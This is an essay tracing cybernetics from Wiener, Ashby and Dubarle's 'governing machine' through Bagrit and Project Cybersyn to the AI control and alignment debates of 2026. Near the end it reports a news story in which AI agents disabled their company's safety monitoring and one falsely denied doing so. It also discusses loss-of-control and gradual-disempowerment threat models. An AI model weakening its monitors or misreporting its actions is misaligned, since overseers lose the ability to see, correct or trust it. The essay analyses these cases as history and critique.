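The first wave of enthusiasm for cybernetics outlasted Dartmouth and, by Pias's dating, ended in the mid-1970s. An introduction for young readers, published in East Berlin in 1977, urged them to study cybernetics, and he considers this one of the last such appeals. He mentions several possible reasons for the decline without choosing between them: political disfavour, a failure to gain a footing in institutions, overconfidence, and the ordinary splitting of a field into specialities. He does not list the rise of AI, although it could be part of that splitting. Fredrikzon detects regret in Pias that a science with such large claims shrank to improving machines and programs, which also suggests this connection.

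Pias bases this chronology mostly on the German-speaking countries. In the United States, the word "cybernetics" lost its standing earlier. Pias notes that the scientist Walter Rosenblith told a surprised Berlin audience in 1965 that no American wanted to be called a cyberneticist any more, because too many people had jumped on the "cybernetic bandwagon". The prefix "cyber-" returned in the 1980s in "cyberpunk" and "cyberspace", largely through popular culture.

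Money probably mattered too. In his review, McCarthy attributes much of AI's growth in America to the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, and to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its new office for computing research. He thinks AI would have grown much more slowly if it had needed approval from committees of physicists, psychologists and engineers. Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the main American centre of cybernetics in the 1960s, was barely solvent by 1970. McCarthy benefited from ARPA money and was unsympathetic to cybernetics, but his account supports Pias's suggestion about institutions.

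### Bagrit and the division of labour

While AI researchers were dropping the word "cybernetics", writers on automation took it up. The term "cybernation" probably dates from 1962, when Donald Michael published *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*. It meant both automation by computers and feedback and the society people expected it to produce. Müggenburg and Pias argue that these writers used the prestige of cybernetics but ignored what cyberneticians were building.

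Their main example is Sir Leon Bagrit, a British computer manufacturer who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 1964. Bagrit wanted machines to take over all routine work, in the manager's office as well as the factory, and people to keep the decisions that nobody can reduce to rules. He thought automation had only one real purpose, "to help us to become full human beings", and he wanted schools to prepare people for the free time it would bring.

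Bagrit also dismissed any idea of thinking machines as "nonsense". Müggenburg and Pias explain that he had to deny that machines could think because he argued that they would take over routine work and leave thinking to people.

Others divided the work between people and machines in a similar way. In 1960, before he went to ARPA, Licklider reported that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went on clerical preparation such as searching, calculating and plotting, which a computer could do for him. *The Triple Revolution*, a manifesto sent to President Johnson in 1964, argued that once machines produced the wealth, the economic problem would be how to distribute abundance, and called for a guaranteed income and large public programmes.

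Müggenburg and Pias suspect that routine matters more to people than Bagrit assumed, because habits of body and mind help to form a person. Practising scales is repetitive, for example, but a pianist who left it to a machine would not be freer to play.

### Machines built to surprise

The cyberneticians of the same decade had other aims. In a 1962 forecast for 1984, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask also expected machines to take over the work fit for automata, but he wanted those machines to be organised like living things. He imagined an aircraft that changed shape like a bird to suit the air, and a pipeline modelled on a mammal's heart and arteries.

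At von Foerster's laboratory, Ashby built a device he called Grandfather's Clock, with fifty lamps behind coloured discs. Each disc could turn to one of four colours, depending on the other discs and on the machine's past. The fifty discs could form 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns. Von Foerster remembered Ashby watching them for hours.

Ashby made a simpler box for teaching beginners. It had two switches and two lamps, and he asked his students to work out how the switches controlled the lamps. The switches had four possible positions and the lamps had four possible patterns. If the box had no memory, a student could describe it with a table that gives one lamp pattern for each switch position. There are 4⁴ = 256 such tables, and trying each of the four switch positions once is enough to find the right one.

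But the box had an internal state that changed with each use. Suppose it has two states, A and B. With both switches on, it might light the left lamp in state A and then move to B, where the same switch position lights the right lamp. The student's table would then have two conflicting entries for one switch position. A full description has to give a lamp pattern and a next state for each combination of switch position and current state. There are eight such combinations with eight possible results each, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible descriptions. (Some describe the same behaviour, such as those that differ only in which state is called A.) With four internal states, the number is 16¹⁶, about 18 billion billion. Von Foerster recalled that the real box had vastly more than four states.

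Von Foerster built a general theory on such devices in 1970. He called a machine non-trivial if its response depends on an internal state that changes with the machine's history. The machine becomes trivial if that state stops changing or stops affecting the response. Of the 16,777,216 two-state descriptions, 130,816 (less than 1%) meet either condition.

Müggenburg and Pias say that the students' task was impossible in principle, although the box was completely determined and anyone who opened it could analyse it. They are right about the task as Ashby set it, because no fixed table matches switch positions to lamps. But their claim is too strong if the student may describe internal states and knows a limit on how many there are. Whenever two descriptions that fit the observations so far predict different lamps for some sequence of switch positions, the student can try that sequence and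 rule out at least one of them. Because the number of descriptions is finite, the student will eventually be able to predict everything the box does from then on. For a box with many states, however, this could take longer than the age of the universe.

Von Foerster did not want every machine to be like this. He thought a toaster should toast and a car should respond predictably to its driver. He objected to people treating one another in the same way, and he described American schools as institutions for making children trivial. This narrows the gap between the two camps, since Bagrit was discussing machines for factories and offices while Ashby was building models for a laboratory and a classroom. They disagreed mainly over whether a machine could share the qualities that Bagrit reserved for people. Müggenburg and Pias think it could be misleading to look for a single cybernetic view of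 the question, and they describe their own contrast as deliberately pointed.

### The return of neural networks

Neural networks, which Minsky abandoned after 1956, are now the basis of the leading AI systems. Lo argues that machine learning, the branch of AI that includes them, is closer to cybernetics than the rest of AI is, because it took over the cyberneticians' use of the word "learning" for machines.

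The mathematics supports this. Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons, to correct its errors. In the simplest case, with one weight and a correction proportional to the error, the error follows the same formula as in the feedback systems of 1943, and if the correction is too large, the error swings more and more widely. McCarthy had called roughly this kind of feedback, acting on finely graded quantities, misguided. But today's networks run as programs on general-purpose digital computers, as he had wanted, so both of Lo's traditions contributed to them.

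These networks resemble large Ashby boxes only in part. They are hard to predict from outside, but by von Foerster's definition a language model whose weights no longer change is trivial, because the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next word. It is hard to predict because its table of inputs and outputs is so large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten fragments, while Ashby's students needed only four rows for a box without memory. A chatbot does behave like a non-trivial machine for someone who looks only at the latest message, because the earlier conversation also affects the reply.

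Researchers with access to a network can inspect every weight, just as they could open the Ashby box. The box's wiring would explain its behaviour completely, but billions of weights do not by themselves explain why a network gave a particular answer. Networks are easier to study in another respect, because researchers can copy one and restart it from the same point as often as they like, while each trial changed the state of Ashby's box.

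Bagrit's division of labour has held up less well. AI systems now solve some open mathematical problems, and such work is a clear example of the thinking he reserved for people.

Few people in 1964 would have called finding a mathematical proof routine. A defender of Bagrit could reply that mathematics was always suited to machines, because a computer can check a formal proof step by step, which makes finding one a well-defined problem in the terms of the Dartmouth proposal. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If "routine" means whatever machines turn out to be able to do, Bagrit's division can never be wrong, but a school cannot use it to decide what to prepare its pupils for. McCarthy more usefully asked critics of AI to name the easiest task they thought computers could not do.

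## Machines that govern, from 1948 to the AI risk debates of 2026

Bagrit wanted people to keep the decisions that nobody can reduce to rules. Sixteen years before his lectures, Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987), a French Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, had imagined a machine that would take political decisions as well. He described this governing machine in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. He later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique in Paris, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*.

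### Dubarle's article and Wiener's reply

In a note to his 2016 essay, Pias describes Dubarle's article as a review of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*. That book appeared in 1950, so he must be mistaken. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, which came out on 22 October 1948, according to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010). The article names the book, and Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group critical of technology, reprints the full text in *Règne machinal* (2021). Wiener, who quotes the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, also calls it a review of *Cybernetics*. Pias probably confused the two books because of those quotations.

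Dubarle began with the speed of the new calculating machines. One of them could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He grouped these calculators with gun predictors, chess-playing machines and machines that might run a bank, because they all collect information and turn it into knowledge or decisions. He suggested that a state could collect figures on production and markets, forecast the most likely outcome and choose its policy accordingly.

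His model of government came from von Neumann's game theory. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game its citizens played. Without violence, it could leave anyone else with a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, because people change how they behave when they see the results of the game so far, whereas the rules of chess stay the same. His example was the previous month's American presidential election, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted Truman's defeat. He thought forecasts of a society could be stable only if most people either remained unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them or willingly left their decisions to a few privileged players. A government that relied on such forecasts would therefore have a reason to keep its citizens ignorant or obedient.

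Dubarle ended by advising the cyberneticians to recruit some anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. He seems not to have known that Mead, Bateson and Northrop had been in the Macy group from the start. He also soon stopped raising the alarm. Triclot reports that in September 1950 Dubarle told readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

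Wiener admired the article but thought the governing machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he thought, was that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He believed that both sides in the Cold War were already doing the second. He also regarded any office, army or corporation that uses people as cogs as a machine. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be.

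### The purpose put into the machine

Ten years later Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program at IBM. It scored each position by factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and it used the record of past games to adjust the weight of each factor. Ashby had asked in 1952 whether a machine could outplay its designer, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, this program could beat the man who had programmed it.

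Wiener then argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but one that works faster than they do can finish its task before they understand what it is doing. He compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can no longer sense their position and so cannot stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles.

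The third problem was the machine's goal. A machine that had learned war from war games might win on points but sacrifice national survival if the rules of the games did not match what the country wanted. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere in time, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, press coverage presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who had imagined machines conquering mankind. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to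 have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

Wiener's argument did not require a machine to have a will, though Samuel was right that his program had none. The program in the bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins the owner by doing what he asked. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions describes the danger well, since an incomplete instruction can have consequences that its author never considered. Samuel had supplied the factors and the learning rule, but he could not have foreseen the weights his program used to beat him.

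After Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. That was a fair judgement on the twenty years after the warning. But in the same comments Samuel noted that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 partly because he wrongly expected them to remain far less complex than brains. If so, Wiener had some reason to become more worried.

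Wiener also explained why it is hard to state a purpose in advance. In his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), quoted in The Marginalian (2019), he asks what people should do when good and evil are not clearly separated and they have to work out in each situation who is a friend. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger came from "essentially intellectual laziness" about what people can leave to machines.

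The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019) and builds an argument for alignment on it. Russell argues that engineers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal, because people cannot state their purposes completely. A machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because it can learn something about what they want from their decision.

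In the bottle factory, for example, suppose the program estimates a 60% chance that another month's bottles will sell, with a gain of 10 if they do and a loss of 10 if they do not. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it first asks an owner who knows the market, the expected value rises to 6, because the owner stops every run that would lose money. If the program put the chance of a sale at 100%, asking would add nothing. But if the owner judges correctly only 60% of the time, the expected value after asking is also 2, and with a worse owner the program would do better not to ask. Russell's proposal therefore works best when people have the information that Wiener feared they would lack.

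### Pias on politics and the closed future

Wiener and Russell are concerned with feedback that fails, while Pias is more concerned with what happens to politics when people expect it to succeed. His argument begins with the theory of goal-seeking, which described a hand lifting a glass and a gun tracking an aircraft, and seemed to apply equally well to an economy. In the 1960s, Pias writes, some people came to believe that they could define a goal, install a system and leave it to produce the result. The Germanist Pierre Bertaux, for example, hoped that national borders would disappear and that humanity would share a single apparatus for prediction.

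Pias thinks such a system rules less through persons, institutions and laws than through environments, scenarios and constant monitoring. A city that wants less traffic, for example, could ban cars on certain days, which is an order that citizens can read, break or challenge in court. Or it could let a computer change the road tolls every few minutes according to sensors in the street. Drivers' surroundings then change until enough of them stay at home, though no one has ordered them to.

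Finally, if a system reliably reaches its goal, people can speak of the future as already settled, and Pias says that the tense of cybernetics is the future perfect, in which everything "will have been". Drivers in the example might stop debating whether traffic should fall and argue only about whether the tolls are working. Shapiro summarises the outcome as the removal of all "intuition, judgment, and debate" from politics. In the essay itself, the strongest version of this claim comes from the philosopher Vilém Flusser, who thought that a world of networked, self-correcting machines would have no politics in the modern sense. Pias finds this view relevant to the age of big data, but he does not claim that politics has ended.

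At the end of the essay he calls the result "perhaps" the ultimate cybernetic illusion. He borrows the historian Reinhart Koselleck's distinction between the "space of experience" (what people remember) and the "horizon of expectation" (what they think may come). Modern politics needs a gap between the two, because people who want reform have to expect something they have not yet experienced. A music service that chooses songs based on what a listener has already played is a small example of how the gap could close. The illusion would be to mistake a continuation of the past for the only possible future.

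One weakness of this argument is that someone still has to choose the target, and people can fight over that choice as fiercely as over any law. Pias's own example of climate simulation also counts against it. He notes that researchers produce these scenarios so that people will act to avoid the outcome, and decades of climate forecasts have led to much political argument.

There is also little evidence that the method has worked on whole societies. Wiener doubted that it could. In a passage of *Cybernetics* quoted by TECFA, a unit at the University of Geneva, he objects that social statistics cover too short a period, since an invention such as the Bessemer process for making steel changes what the figures describe. Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, calls the broader social applications of cybernetics "an almost unequivocal failure".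 This does not refute Pias, who is describing what people believed, but it means the closed future was mainly an ambition in the period he studies.

Hui mentions a case with much larger effects, China's one-child policy, which he considers an implicit application of cybernetics. The case supports Pias on goals and forecasts but not on the means of rule, because the state enforced the policy through officials, quotas and fines.

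### Cybersyn

Pias cites Project Cybersyn, a system for managing Chile's nationalised industries under President Salvador Allende, just before he turns to rule by environments and monitoring. He had already published an essay about the project in 2004. Riviere (2010) also connects it with Dubarle, whose 1948 article opens the account of computing under Allende in *Allende, la informática y la revolución*.

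The historian Eden Medina tells the story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011), which Pias also cites. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official in the state development agency, invited the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help manage the growing public sector. Their team planned a telex network linking factories to Santiago, software to analyse production figures, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room with seven chairs where officials would review the results. The software compared each factory's figures with the expected range. If a figure fell outside that range, the software alerted the factory first and gave it a set time to fix the problem. The alert went to the next level only if the factory failed to do so.

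Much of this fits Pias's description. The team set targets, monitored continuously and tried to predict trouble. But Beer designed the delay in the alerts to protect the factories from interference, so the system was also meant to limit what the centre could do.

The telex network was the simplest part of the project and the most successful. When truck owners went on strike against the government in October 1972, the network carried about 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out where they had trucks, fuel and shortages, then made the decisions themselves. The operations room remained a prototype, and the simulator never guided policy. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

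Medina also gives reasons for suspicion. Beer wanted workers to help design the models of their factories, but engineers mostly consulted managers. In 1973 Beer complained that people were adopting the tools without changing the organisation of government, and warned that the tools alone could serve oppression. The philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff is more generous, saying in a 2026 interview with the Institute of Network Cultures that in Chile Beer "rarely lost sight of the political purpose".

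Cybersyn is good evidence of the ambition Pias describes, but not of its effect on politics. Chileans argued about their country's future throughout the short project, which never worked well enough to show whether successful feedback would have narrowed their disagreements.

### Two worries in 2026

Wiener's warning leads to the worry that a machine will escape human direction, and Pias's history leads to the worry that machines will direct a society so effectively that people lose their say in where it is going. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), by a panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a related distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and stop meaningfully overseeing them.

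Two cases at OpenAI are examples of the first worry. In "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring", ABC News (October 2026) reported that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

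Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits the case well, because the company could still stop its agents but had lost some of the information it needed to decide when to do so. The false denial made matters worse, since a wrong signal can mislead an operator who would have noticed a missing one. The comparison fails in one respect, because the agents altered the means of observing them, whereas an ataxia patient's limbs do not interfere with the nerves that report on them. The incident also counts further against Samuel's argument, since the agents did something their makers did not intend, whether or not they had a will.

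The following month, AI leaders argued publicly about whether to delegate decisions to AI. Axios (November 2026), in "Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said people should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, according to Newsweek (November 2026), in "Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

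Amodei's distinction is clearer for a single driverless car, which completes a task, than for a whole system of them. A company that routes every car in a city also decides which streets are quiet and which neighbourhoods wait longest, even though each journey is still only a task. His second condition is therefore more important than the first, because the main issue is whether citizens can find out the routing rules and change them.

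Another difficulty is that "surrendering" power implies a moment when people give it up and could refuse. Under the kind of rule Pias describes, there may be no such moment, because each new forecast or monitoring system looks like an aid to decisions that people are still making. This is an inference from his history, and he has not said it about the dispute himself.

The most developed recent version of this worry is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and cooperate, and that as AI replaces human labour and judgement, institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI system seeks power. Dubarle's state still had to force or persuade its citizens to cooperate with the plan, whereas the state that Kulveit and colleagues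 fear could do without that cooperation, so its citizens would have less bargaining power. Their argument depends on AI replacing people very widely, and voters or courts could slow the process. But it does not depend on accurate predictions of society, which was the weak point of the governing machine.

Nosthoff applies the history of cybernetics to AI more directly. In the same interview, she argues that when systems are designed only to keep operating, people lose sight of any purpose. She sees this in the drive to make generative AI ever larger, and contrasts it with training a particular model on particular data for a democratic end. Her complaint resembles Wiener's about know-how and know-what.

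### What an origin can prove

This history has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. People may have taken the words "control" and "feedback" from wartime gunnery, but that does not make a risk they describe with those words any more or less real. The origin of a belief counts against it only if people would have held the belief whether or not it was true, and Wiener could cite a checkers program as evidence, just as present-day researchers can cite incidents. The fact that Wiener gave the warning in 1960 does not show that he was right, either.

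The best reply on Pias's behalf is that a history of concepts can show which questions those concepts make easy to ask. People who think in terms of feedback readily ask whether an operator can correct a machine. They are less likely to ask who chose the target, because the 1943 theory of purpose took the goal as given. If OpenAI could monitor its agents perfectly, it would know what they were doing, but the public would still have no say in what the company used them for.

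Hui names Pias's edition as a key text on cybernetics, but acknowledges that cybernetics and today's AI "belong to two different ages". Lankau (2025) cites the edition in *Human intelligence and autonomy instead of control by IT and AI*, a German essay against teaching by machine, and describes AI as essentially "measurement and control technology". Lankau says the field took the name "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for marketing reasons, because sponsors were easier to find under that name than for a project to control human behaviour with computers.

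The claim about the name is partly right, since McCarthy did want a bold title for the Dartmouth project. But he also wanted to get away from cybernetics, and the proposal was about language, abstraction and creativity in machines, not about controlling people. The description of AI as control technology fits the school software that Lankau criticises, which sets the learning goal in advance, tests pupils constantly and varies only the steps towards it. It also fits the way engineers train a neural network by correcting its errors. It does not fit a finished model proving a theorem, because the model is not holding any outside process to a target.

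Lankau concludes that people need not fear the machines, only what other people do with them, because machines have no consciousness, intentions or goals. This conclusion is close to Wiener's view in 1950, but it does not follow from calling AI a control technology. By the 1943 definition of purpose, a machine can have a goal without being conscious of it. A homing torpedo has a goal in this sense and, without wanting anything, can turn back towards the ship that fired it.
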